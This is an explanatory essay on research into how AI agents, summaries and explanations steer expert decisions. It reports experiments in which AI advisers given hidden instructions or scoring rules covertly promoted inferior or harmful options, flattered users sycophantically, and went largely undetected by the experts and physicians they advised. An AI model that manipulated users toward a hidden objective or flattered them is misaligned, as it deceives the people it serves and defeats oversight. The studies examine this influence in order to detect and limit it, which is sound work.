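Researchers could count the dermatologists' mistakes because every exam question had a designated correct answer, but few decisions inside an organisation have one. A board that closes a training programme never finds out what the programme would have achieved if it had stayed open. Before the board decides, someone has to choose what to measure, which groups to compare and how much weight to give each case, and competent colleagues would choose differently. Anthropic describes such decisions as depending on the experience and values of whoever makes them.

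Most reviewers look for errors. They rerun the code, check the arithmetic and compare quotations with their sources. Suppose one analyst measures a farm programme by crop yield per hectare and finds that it works, while another measures yield per dollar spent and finds that it doesn't. If both calculated correctly, both reports pass review. They would also pass if an AI agent had picked the measure and neither analyst had thought about the alternative. A reviewer who looks only for errors misses the agent's influence because the decision contains no error. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article, makes the same point about software teams choosing a library or designing a database.

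To detect this kind of deference, someone has to change the advice and see whether the decision changes with it.

### The farming cooperative

The trial that Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin published in October 2026 did this with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of interventions. Each played the lead analyst for Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised a voluntary advisory service. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or discontinue it, and had set a threshold of roughly a 3–4% gain in productivity. Participants received records of farms that had chosen whether to enrol, and had to submit an estimate of the service's effect, a confidence interval and a recommendation. They worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8.

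Four analytical decisions lay between the data and the estimate. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the two options for each, and it is easy to see why a competent analyst might choose either:

| Decision | One option | The other option | What the choice depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare | Whether money or land is scarcer |
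| Method of comparison | Compare enrolled farms with the rest, adjusting for known differences | Compare how much each group changed over time (difference-in-differences) | Which hidden differences between farms seem likelier |
| Farms covered | The full membership | Enrolled farms only | Whether the board cares about farms that might join or those that did |
| Weighting | By production | Every farm equally | Whether the aim is total output or the typical farm |

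For every participant and every decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to make "a strong but honest case" for that option without fabricating evidence or hiding information, and to change its position if the data clearly supported the other option. A separate coin flip determined the final recommendation. Participants did not know about any of this.

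Participants chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions, where 50% would mean no influence. The flip rate, which compares choices under opposite leans, was 72 percentage points. If nobody reacted against the agent, about 72 of every 100 decisions would have gone the other way had the coin toss given the agent the opposite lean. In another 14, participants would have chosen the agent's option anyway, and in the last 14 they chose the other option despite the agent.

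Many participants had probably not formed a view when the agent offered one. According to KIberblick, the agent stated its side first in 77% of decisions, and in 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The article compares this to anchoring, the tendency for people's judgments to shift towards the first figure or proposal they see, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974.

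Indifference can't explain all of the switching. When participants had already taken a side and the agent argued against it, they switched 60% of the time. That was 53 points more often than when the agent agreed with them, which implies that only about 7% switched in that case. A good argument should sometimes change an analyst's mind, and some participants may have weighed the agent's carefully. But a coin flip had determined which side the agent argued, so chance affected even careful participants' conclusions.

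The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 points, with a *p*-value of 0.069 (results below 0.05 are conventionally called statistically significant). With about 25 people in each randomly assigned group, 17 points is roughly four people. A trial of this size could neither establish such an effect nor rule it out. Herdağdelen and colleagues also tested whether the lean led people to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate. It raised that risk by 23 points, which was also not significant (*p* = 0.110).

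The weak effect at the last step doesn't show that participants controlled the conclusion. By then the analytical choices had produced an estimate, and the board's bar largely determined which recommendation followed from it. In an exploratory analysis, the leans on the four analytical decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have predicted 61%, so knowing the coin flips helped with about ten more people out of 50. The 82% figure is imprecise because four coin flips have 16 outcomes, with only about three people in each. Still, it fits the way the task worked, and the insurance manager's claim works the same way once someone has settled the cause of the damage.

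### What the analysts said afterwards

Participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated points the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Nobody guessed that someone had set the agent's position in advance. Participants who went with that position every time were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

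The analysts were not necessarily hiding anything or deceiving themselves. If the agent's argument for yield per hectare convinced an analyst, that argument became her reason, and giving it is an honest answer to a question about why she chose the measure. People often repeat arguments from textbooks and colleagues without naming the source. The 15% figure shows that the analysts' explanations were a poor way to detect the agent's influence, but it doesn't prove that the other 85% were unaware of it. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture.

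Experts' accounts of their own decisions can leave out outside influences even when no AI is involved. An article in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The listed price influenced the agents, who averaged seven to nine years' experience, as much as it influenced undergraduates. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property's features, the neighbourhood and their own judgment.

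Many organisations ask decision-makers to record their reasons as evidence that they thought about the case. At Greenfields, those records would have contained good reasons whichever way the coin landed.

### How far the result generalises

The management scholar Nicolai Foss discussed the trial in a November 2026 essay, "The Illusion of 'a Human in the Loop'?". *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion* (Heil, 2026) gives an account of it. Foss uses Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority. He is more interested in the mechanism than the percentage, and writes that an agent "can exercise substantial influence over a decision without formally making that decision." He warns against using the trial to estimate how often experts defer in general. The trial had one setting, a fairly small group and one main configuration of the agent, and no organisation faced the consequences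 of the result.

His most important reservation is that hidden instructions amplified the agent's preferences. An agent told to argue for one side will probably push harder than one that is only helping with an analysis, so 86% may be well above the usual rate. But the researchers could hardly have measured the effect without instructions. In 123 supplementary simulations, the unmodified agent chose the same combination of options 91% of the time, so nearly every participant would have worked with an agent that favoured the same options, leaving almost nobody to compare them with.

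The simulations show that the agent favors some interpretations without being told to, and the trial shows that experts often accept an interpretation when the agent argues for it. Neither measures how often people accept the interpretations the agent favors when uninstructed. That rate might be lower than in the trial, because an uninstructed agent argues less. It might be higher in some cases, because an agent that writes code for yield per hectare without mentioning other measures gives the analyst no reason to notice that there was a choice.

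The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. An agronomist might have had firmer views on how to measure a farm's productivity. But IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, notes that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect. With 50 people, the trial could have missed moderate differences. The result is still plausible because there was no error for experienced participants to notice, just as the CVs in the hiring experiment were equally strong.

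The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. Registering a plan in advance stops researchers from choosing, after seeing the data, whichever analysis gives the most striking result, and registering late weakens that protection. It would be hard to produce a 72-point difference between randomly assigned groups by picking a convenient analysis, but the late registration is another reason for caution about the smaller effects.

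AI advice that people find convincing doesn't always change their decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to an AI chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. They judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. The chatbots also shared more facts and stated their opinions more often. Donation decisions did not differ between the groups.

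People may come to a donation with settled values and a sense of what they can afford, whereas few have firm views on how to weight farms. Another difference is that Cheung compared groups with different kinds of adviser. If the chatbots encouraged some people to give more and others to give less, the effects could have cancelled out. The coin flips at Greenfields separated the two directions. Cheung's result is therefore good evidence that access to a persuasive chatbot need not change what people do overall, but weaker evidence that its opinions have no effect on individuals.

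The agent's influence may also improve analyses. According to IT之家, 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. All 50 participants in the randomised trial had the agent, so this comparison was not randomised, and differences between the people who did the analyses may explain part of the gap. Even a much smaller improvement would matter to a cooperative deciding how to spend its members' money. Foss accepts that deference can be useful, since an agent may suggest better assumptions or catch errors a person would have missed.

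Agents don't always make work more reliable. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals with varying data science experience thought aloud while using the same agent to complete a company's hiring assessment. Those who delegated more finished more of the task but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often left some of the task unfinished so they could break the problem into parts and scrutinise the agent's output. The sample is too small for precise estimates, and participants chose how much to delegate, so the weaker ones may have delegated more.

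If the reported improvement at Greenfields is even roughly right, the agent prevented many mistakes and also settled most of the judgment calls. A reviewer would see cleaner reports and have less reason to reopen them. For a single report, letting the agent decide may be worthwhile, because both options were defensible and the code was more likely to work. The drawback is easier to see when the same agent makes many decisions.

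### Several approvals, one set of premises

Five decisions with two options each can combine in 32 ways. An unmodified agent that settles on one combination in 91% of runs gives its users a consistent and defensible analysis, but it also makes agreement among them much less informative. Foss gives the example of three departments recommending the same investment. A board would normally find this reassuring, because any of the three might have concluded otherwise. If all three used the same AI system, they may agree because they started from the same premises.

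Analysts whose agents favor the same option could agree much more often than analysts working alone. If three analysts working alone are each equally likely to pick either of two defensible options, all three will agree 25% of the time. If their agents all favor the same option and each analyst follows the agent 86% of the time, as participants did in the trial, all three will agree 64% of the time. Over four such decisions, the chance that they produce three identical analyses rises from 1 in 256 to about 1 in 6.

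If the analysts go with the lean only 65% of the time, all three will agree on a single choice 32% of the time, not far above the original 25%. The size of the problem therefore depends heavily on how much the hidden instructions inflated the trial's result, and also on how independent the analysts were to begin with. Analysts who studied from the same textbook or use the same office template already share premises, and few real choices are as evenly balanced as a coin toss.

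A shared default could also make an insurer more consistent. Two people with the same kind of water damage should not receive different rulings because different managers opened their files. But the insurer should not count each manager's approval as separate evidence. Heil quotes Foss's suggestion that organisations distinguish "multiple human approvals" from "multiple independent evaluations". An organisation could reasonably want several approvals for accountability while admitting that it has only one independent evaluation.

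Asking more people to check the work may not restore the missing independence. Foss thinks oversight requires expertise, independent judgment and effective authority, which includes enough time and freedom from pressure to approve. He thinks the trial bears mainly on independent judgment. A conscientious reviewer who adopts the agent's assumptions before looking at the evidence can still add little scrutiny. Heil describes a workshop in which users of Microsoft's Copilot assistant checked that an answer had sources but not whether those sources were current. The sources had not been updated that year.

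According to IT之家, the researchers warned that a false consensus could also weaken the independence of AI safety reviews. For example, two teams assessing a new model might both ask the same agent which test results matter most. Their reports would then agree partly because of the agent's default, even if neither team made a mistake. Using agents from different companies would help only if those agents have different defaults, and simulations of one agent can't show whether they do.

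### Advisers with a hidden objective

The agent at Greenfields argued honestly for options that a competent analyst might have chosen anyway. An experiment published in *PNAS* in September 2026 instead tested advisers that covertly promoted options worse than the best one available. In an earlier version of the paper, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 233 people to one of three AI advisers. The first was neutral and tried to serve the user. The second had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option, and the third had both a hidden objective and a set of established psychological tactics.

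Participants considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker or weight-loss medication, or emotional problems, such as a fight with a close friend. Each scenario had four options, one of which the researchers designed to be best. The inferior purchases included a product that did not exist and one that tied the buyer to a subscription, while the inferior ways of coping included avoidance and self-blame. People rated the options, talked to the adviser for at least ten turns and rated them again. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) explains that the hidden objective was a scoring rule in the adviser's instructions, which gave it 100 points if the user chose the target option, 50 for another inferior option and none for the best one.

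Both misaligned advisers raised the odds that people preferred an inferior option by roughly five to eight times. The shift reached 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for emotional problems. People also switched to the best option less often for purchases, in about 5% of cases with either misaligned adviser compared with 31.7% with the neutral one, according to the earlier version.

Participants still mostly liked the advice. For purchases, 97.5% called the neutral adviser helpful, compared with 86.8% for the adviser with only a hidden objective and 78.9% for the one that also used tactics. Nonalgorithmic, a publication by Azra Bihorac, concludes from this that clinicians' satisfaction with an AI system gives a hospital little evidence of whether the system serves its users.

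The psychological tactics did not reliably increase the effect, but they may have made the adviser easier to spot. Among people who discussed purchases, nobody volunteered a suspicion that the neutral adviser had ulterior motives, compared with 13.2% for the hidden-objective adviser and 28.9% for the one that used tactics. At Greenfields, nobody worked out that the agent had been assigned its position. An honest argument for a reasonable option contains fewer warning signs, such as a recommended product that turns out not to exist.

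The two results are closer in size than they appear from the headline numbers. The 72-point difference at Greenfields comes from comparing agents that leaned in opposite directions, while Sabour and colleagues compared a misaligned adviser with a neutral one. A fairer comparison uses the 36 points between the trial's 86% and 50%, the rate with no influence. That is close to the 38-point shift for purchases, though the tasks and participants were so different that the match may be a coincidence. The *PNAS* scenarios were hypothetical, and people reported preferences without spending money. The advisers had personality profiles of the participants, which many real systems would lack.

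Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) found similar steering among specialists in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*. They asked 225 physicians from 42 countries, all with expertise in neurocritical care, to make diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymised cases from that field. Each physician worked with the same model under two sets of secret instructions, one to steer towards the correct option and one towards a harmful one. The share of harmful decisions was 2% under the first set and 49% under the second, while the share of correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%. Clinical experience gave no clear protection. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision when the model had the harmful instructions, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians suspected systematic steering.

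Expert consensus had established which clinical options were correct and which were harmful, so a hospital could detect this kind of steering by having other specialists review a sample of cases without the AI. The same audit would be much less useful at Greenfields. If an independent analyst preferred yield per dollar to yield per hectare, the board would learn that two competent people disagreed, which was true before anyone consulted the agent. To find out how much the agent's leaning had shaped its policy, the board would have to compare many decisions or rerun the analysis with an agent that argued the other way.

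## Can a summary steer a decision without recommending anything?

The agent at Greenfields argued for its options, and an organisation could try to avoid that kind of influence by banning advice. The insurance company might tell its software to summarise each claim and never suggest an outcome. A model that reduces sixty pages to one still has to choose what to keep, what to put first and how firmly to word it, and any of these choices can favour payment or refusal. This casts doubt on the assumption behind orientation framing, that a manager who receives only information is free to judge for herself.

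### What the summary leaves out

A one-page summary of a sixty-page file omits nearly everything, and most of these omissions are harmless. Leaving out something like the second surveyor's report can do harm, and the manager can't catch it by looking for false sentences because the omission doesn't create any.

Omissions can also change the impression a text gives. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users* describes a study, first presented in December 2025, in which language-model summaries changed the sentiment of product reviews in 26.5% of cases, partly by leaving out nuances that came late in the text. The researchers then picked examples in which the framing had changed drastically, such as from negative to positive, and recruited 70 people to read either the original reviews or the summaries. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases,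 compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The university describes customers as "32% more likely" to buy, but the gap is 32 percentage points, or about 62% in relative terms.

This gap measures the effect of badly distorted summaries, which is larger than the effect of typical ones. If summaries that preserve the sentiment have no effect on buyers, and the 26.5% that change it are all as distorted as the selected examples, the average effect would be about 8 points (0.265 × 32). It would be smaller if some of the changes were mild or made a product look worse. The average would matter to an insurer concerned with total payouts, but a claimant whose own file got a distorted summary would care about the 32-point gap.

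The models were also old or small, including GPT-3.5-turbo and several open models, and current ones probably distort a short review less often. But a review is a few paragraphs long, and a model summarizing a claims file has to discard far more. The researchers tried 18 ways to reduce the distortions and stop the models from making up facts. Some worked for particular models and tasks, but none worked for all of them, and some made the models less reliable in other ways.

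### What the reader sees first

An insurer could reply that the manager can always read the full file. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested how much that helps by varying whether people read an AI summary before or after some of the material it covers. They showed 278 American adults four Amazon products (a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and bin bags) and asked them to imagine buying each one for a friend. Everyone first saw the seller's description. Some participants, chosen at random, then read an AI summary of customer reviews followed by four of the reviews, and the rest read the four reviews first. After each step, they rated the product on a five-point scale and their likelihood of buying it on another scale.

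The researchers wrote a positive and a negative version of each summary by reversing the judgments in Amazon's text. Both versions covered the same features, but a camera with fast autofocus in one had slow autofocus in the other. Across the four products, each participant saw every combination of positive and negative summaries and reviews.

Reading a summary moved people's ratings of a product an average of 0.64 points in the summary's direction. The researchers' statistical model implies a shift of about 0.89 points when people read the summary before the reviews and 0.39 when they read it after. The reviews had about the same influence in either order.

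Part of the difference is reasonable, because someone who has already read four reviews has less to learn from a summary. But by the same reasoning, the reviews should have had less influence when they came second, and they didn't. When the two sources conflicted, participants sided more with the reviews, even if they had read the summary first. In this experiment, people could recover from a misleading summary by reading the customer reviews.

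The experimenters showed everyone the reviews, which doesn't happen in an office. Wang and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that people who see an AI summary in Google's search results are less likely to click on links. The insurance manager glanced at one of the two surveyors' reports, so she would have recovered from a misleading summary only if she had picked the right report.

Siding with the reviews may not have been good judgment, either, because a faithful summary of several hundred reviews would be better evidence of whether a camera works than four reviews are. A manager who reads one vivid letter from a claimant and ignores an accurate summary of the rest of the file has also made a mistake. Reading sources helps most when the reader sees enough of them to judge whether the summary is fair.

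Participants ranked the reviews as more helpful than the summaries. Yet in about 28% of cases, the summary they ranked lower moved their rating further than the reviews did. The reverse happened in about 5% of cases. Wang and colleagues think people failed to recognise the summaries' influence. That would fit the Greenfields trial, where few analysts mentioned the agent when they explained their choices. However, the researchers asked about helpfulness, and someone whose first impression turned out to be wrong could reasonably call the summary unhelpful while knowing that it had influenced her.

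### Tone and certainty

Negative summaries had much more influence than positive ones. When the summary came first, the estimated shift was about 1.5 points towards a negative summary and only 0.3 towards a positive one. The seller's description may already have made people favourable, leaving less room for praise to raise their ratings. If the same is true of insurance claims, a summary that opens with doubts about how well the owner maintained her house could hurt her more than a favourable opening would help.

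Wording can also change how certain a claim sounds while the facts stay the same. Suppose the surveyor wrote that the damage "could be consistent with seepage, although access to the pipe was limited". A summary that reads "the surveyor found seepage" drops only a few words but turns a possibility into a finding. University of Pennsylvania's *Narrative License* gives an invented example from research writing, in which a cautious author reports that, among 80 undergraduates, those who used social media more had slightly higher anxiety scores, while a less careful author announces that social media causes anxiety. The example does not measure how often language models make this kind of change.

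A calm, even-handed tone can mislead too. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Govers and others in which AI summaries of social media discussions led people to see polarised threads as balanced. In the insurer's file, "the surveyors considered several possible causes" could accurately describe two reports that contradict each other. A manager who read that sentence would have no reason to expect a disagreement, and so less reason to open the reports.

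### Which causal story it tells

In the insurer's case, an account of what caused the damage comes close to a ruling. Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, studied how one person can change another's reading of objective information by offering an explanation for it. In their experiment, which involved only people, the explanations systematically shifted beliefs and were more persuasive when they fitted the facts. The people who supplied the explanations anticipated this and tailored them accordingly.

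Checking a summary against the file may therefore give the manager less protection than she expects. Stained plaster fits slow seepage, but it also fits a burst pipe that nobody noticed for a month. Both explanations match the facts, and language models are good at writing explanations that do. To choose between them, the manager would need evidence that fits only one, such as a sudden rise in the water bill. She is unlikely to look for it unless she knows there is a second explanation.

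The wording of a request can also change the causal explanation a model gives. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models six business scenarios in which two things occurred together but the evidence could not establish that one caused the other. In one scenario, companies that had adopted AI agents held fewer meetings. The agents might have reduced the number of meetings, but companies that wanted fewer meetings might also have adopted agents for that reason.

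Each model received each scenario ten times with a request to examine the data academically and ten times with a request for management advice, for 480 responses in total. A response counted as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as a rival explanation or a missing comparison group, but not if it only gave a vague reservation like "for reference only". In a second round, Okumura again asked for advice, then followed up with one sentence asking the model to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships".

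| Model | Cautious when asked for academic scrutiny | Cautious when asked for advice | Cautious after the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% | 98% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 73% |

Nearly all the caution in the advice condition came from one scenario, in which a manager asked how the company should judge whether to adopt AI. The models named a specific problem in 34 of 40 responses to that question. In the other five scenarios, the request was for a proposal, a place to start or a way to justify a plan to colleagues, and only one of the 200 responses was cautious. A request that already assumes a course of action may therefore suppress caution more than a business setting does. Okumura noticed the pattern only after seeing the results, and it depends on a single scenario.

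The academic request and the follow-up both mentioned causal relationships, so they were partly requests for the caution that Okumura then counted. The study is better evidence about what happens when a request doesn't mention causation. A manager who types "summarise this file so that I can explain the refusal" will probably get a more one-sided account than a colleague who types "what do these reports establish about the cause?" The first manager is also less likely to follow up about causation, because she has already assumed the answer.

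Claude Opus 4.7 scored all the responses, including its own. Okumura checked 50 of the scores by hand and agreed with 90% of them. The drop from nearly 100% to below 20% is too large for scoring errors to explain. Because the evidence was weak in all six scenarios, it is less clear how the follow-up question would affect a well-supported conclusion. A model that raised doubts every time it was asked the question would be little help in deciding which conclusions deserve doubt. No people took part, so the study describes the interpretations managers are likely to receive, but not how many managers would act on them.

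### A rationale that makes the answer feel complete

Marcoccia and colleagues found that people almost stopped saying "I don't know" once they could see an AI's answer. A paragraph of explanation can similarly discourage people from asking anything further. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT to answer questions. Participants judged its answers by the explanations, any contradictions they noticed, and any sources. The researchers then tested these features in an experiment with 308 people.

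Each person answered eight factual questions, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. An invented assistant called Theta supplied an answer to each one, and half of its answers were wrong. The researchers prepared the text with ChatGPT and Perplexity and varied whether an answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither:

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Had a follow-up question when Theta was wrong |
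|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 65% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 28% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 47% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 26% |

Agreement with wrong answers was high throughout because the researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong ones by about 5. It had a much larger effect on whether people wanted to know more. The share with a follow-up question fell from 71% to 28% when Theta was right and from 65% to 28% when it was wrong, so people were as satisfied with explanations of wrong answers as with explanations of right ones.

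Sources worked better as a safeguard. On their own, they raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. The sources in this experiment were also mostly accurate and relevant, unlike some of the passages that misled the dermatologists who used CORA.

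Whether an explanation helps overall depends on how often the AI is right. With Theta wrong half the time, people averaged 48% correct with only an explanation and 53% with only sources. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted the same way, they would have scored about 72% with explanations, 69% with sources and 74% with both. An organisation with an accurate model could be right to include explanations, but its staff would catch fewer of the remaining errors than they would with sources alone.

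Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One contained the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Readers agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, so other features of those questions may explain part of the gap. If the contradictions did help readers, that benefit will shrink as models contradict themselves less.

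### A rationale in a real selection process

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, tested written rationales on a real task, screening entries to the 2024 global health equity challenge run by MIT Solve, a platform that funds social entrepreneurs. In the experiment, 228 evaluators (72 experts and 156 community screeners) screened 48 entries against a minimum standard, using a checklist of factual and subjective criteria. Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions, assigned at random: no AI, a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or a recommendation with a written rationale.

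Evaluators were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry when they had AI assistance. Adding a rationale made no significant difference when GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on factual grounds. On subjective grounds, evaluators followed the recommendation 12 points more often if it came with a rationale. This may be because they could check a factual objection against the application but had no similar way to check a judgment of quality. Experts and non-experts reacted similarly.

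Most of the AI's influence apparently came from the recommendation itself. According to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, the technology company Okoone's article about the study, evaluators agreed with GPT-4 in 54% of decisions when they couldn't see its recommendation and in roughly 75% when they could, with or without a rationale. The rationale seems to have mattered mainly for subjective criteria and for rejections.

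Accounts of the study differ on whether the rationales did any harm. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a later version of the paper, covers 3,002 screening decisions. It reports that evaluators given AI recommendations, with or without rationales, did better than those without AI, and that adding a rationale brought no further improvement. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the researchers as finding that bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not. In Wright's account, evaluators who read rationales rejected more entries that a panel of human experts would have advanced. In both accounts, evaluators complied more when given rationales but decided no better than with a bare recommendation.

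Wrongful rejections are hard for an organisation to notice. If MIT Solve advances a weak entry, later judges can still turn it down, but nobody looks again at a good entry that failed the first screening. An insurer that wrongly refuses claims at least hears from some of the claimants.

Evaluators who clicked more while viewing a recommendation to fail an entry on factual grounds were also more likely to override it, especially when it came with a rationale. The rationale may have given them something specific to dispute, though they may also have clicked more because they already disagreed. Léonard Boussioux, one of the researchers, emphasises the benefits in the Foster School of Business' *AI in the Driver's Seat*, reporting that with AI assistance, people who knew nothing about the subject evaluated proposals as effectively as experts. An organisation with thousands of entries and few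 experts could reasonably accept some additional deference in return for that help.

The experiment cannot show whether a summary steers decisions without a recommendation, because everyone who received a rationale also received a recommendation. It does show that adding a written interpretation to a recommendation can increase compliance, mainly on points where readers have the least information to check the interpretation against.

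### From product reviews to case files

The two experiments on summaries involved shoppers making imaginary purchases, and Kim and colleagues used trivia. A claims manager has seen many water-damage claims, must sign the letter, and can be held accountable for it. These differences could make her either easier or harder to steer. Expertise can help people spot errors. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) reports that non-experts diagnosing skin cancer deferred to AI assistance even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its mistakes.

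Those clinicians could look at the skin, but even an experienced manager can't tell that a summary omits a surveyor's report unless she knows the report exists. Expertise should help more with tone and causal stories, since an experienced manager would know that stained plaster has several possible causes. The shoppers also had an advantage over her, because four short reviews take a minute to read, while a sixty-page file takes most of a morning.

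Briefings for senior officials probably resemble the summary-first condition most closely. An official reads the summary first, may never reach the annexes, and often asked for the briefing with a proposal already in mind. That kind of request suppressed caution in Okumura's study. Risk reports may be more vulnerable to the extra influence of negative wording. The shopping experiments give good reason to expect an effect in both cases, but they are a poor guide to how large it would be.

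An organisation could measure the size of this effect itself by using random assignment, as the Greenfields trial did. The insurer would take closed claims in which the evidence supported either ruling and write two accurate one-page summaries of each, neither containing a recommendation. One would open with seepage and the other with the burst pipe. Managers who had never seen the claims would receive one version at random and rule on them. If 60% refused after the first version and 45% after the second, the flip rate would be 15 points. The order of the paragraphs would then be deciding about one in seven of these disputed claims, without any recommendation from the software.

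## Does telling people that the choice is theirs change what they do?

An insurer worried about the influence of its summaries could cheaply add a line of text above each one. The line could warn about quality ("This summary may contain errors"), name the source ("Written by AI"), or state who is responsible ("For orientation only; the final decision is yours"), and these are easy to confuse. The insurer could also change the summary itself so that it lays out the case for a ruling but leaves the ruling implied.

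Each of these would have to work differently. A warning gives the manager a reason to check. A source label gives her a fact she may find relevant. An implied answer leaves the last step of the reasoning to her. A statement of responsibility adds nothing to what she knows about the claim or the software, and she already knows she signs the letters.

Researchers have tested warnings, source labels and implied answers. But no known experiment has compared the decisions of people who were shown "for orientation only" or "the final decision is yours" with those of people who were not. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) lists 18 studies of how people handle AI output that may be wrong. The studies cover disclaimers, highlighted text, source citations and training, but none tests a statement that the user decides. All the evidence below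 is therefore indirect evidence about the effect of such statements.

If telling people that the choice is theirs reduced the flip rate from 30 percentage points to 20, a direct test would need between 2,500 and 3,000 decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. The Greenfields trial had only 200.

Most participants in Greenfields followed the agent, even though they submitted the recommendation themselves and so had every reason to think the choice was theirs. This suggests that a written reminder might make people think harder about their responsibility, but they wouldn't learn from it that they have one.

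### Warnings that the AI may be wrong

The largest experiment on warnings concerned sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o. The model had hidden instructions to treat whatever the person had done as reasonable and justified. Three groups saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation, and a fourth saw no label.

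The table gives each banner's effect compared with no banner, in standard deviations. An effect of −0.18 on trust means that about 57% of the people who saw no banner trusted the chatbot more than the average person who saw the banner did.

| Banner | Moral trust in the chatbot | Chatbot seemed objective | Belief that they were in the right | Intention to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
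| It is an AI, not a human | No clear change | No clear change | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| It may agree with you even when you are wrong | −0.18 | −0.11 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| The same, plus a statement that this harms relationships and well-being | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

The effects on trust and perceived objectivity in the two lower rows were statistically significant, but none of the effects in the last two columns was. People who read an explicit warning thought slightly less of the chatbot and were less inclined to use it again, but they were about as convinced that they had behaved well.

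The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests, because the effects on perception were small too. The researchers had decided beforehand that 0.15 was the smallest effect they would care about. For people's belief that they were in the right, the margin of error includes reductions of up to 0.19 and 0.20 for the two explicit warnings, so an effect as large as the one on trust remains possible. The result for repairing the conflict is firmer, at least for the strongest warning, because the margin of error rules out an improvement of more than 0.09. Everyone talked to the same flattering chatbot, so the experiment didn't measure how much influence there was for a warning to remove. Earlier experiments had established that such chatbots make people less willing to repair a conflict.

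Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons why the warnings did so little. Sycophancy may work by making people feel understood and cared for, and none of the banners changed that feeling. People may also accept that a chatbot flatters other users but doubt that it is flattering them. Or the warning may make them wrongly think they understand how the system works, which could make them more comfortable relying on it. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Research on flattery between people fits the first, since flattery can affect people who know it is insincere.

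A warning might work better on a claims summary, since a surveyor's report is less personal than a quarrel with a friend. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested a warning on a professional task. They asked 186 fourth-year medical students to choose between two diagnoses in each of three deliberately ambiguous cases. A reply attributed to ChatGPT then argued for the diagnosis the student had not chosen. Half the students also saw a prominent notice: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

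Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it. However, their average weight of advice was 0.15, half the average in earlier research on advice, and a warning can't do much for people who already give advice little weight. The estimate is also imprecise, since the data are compatible with the notice halving the odds of a change or more than doubling them. The word "fail" in the paper's title is therefore too strong.

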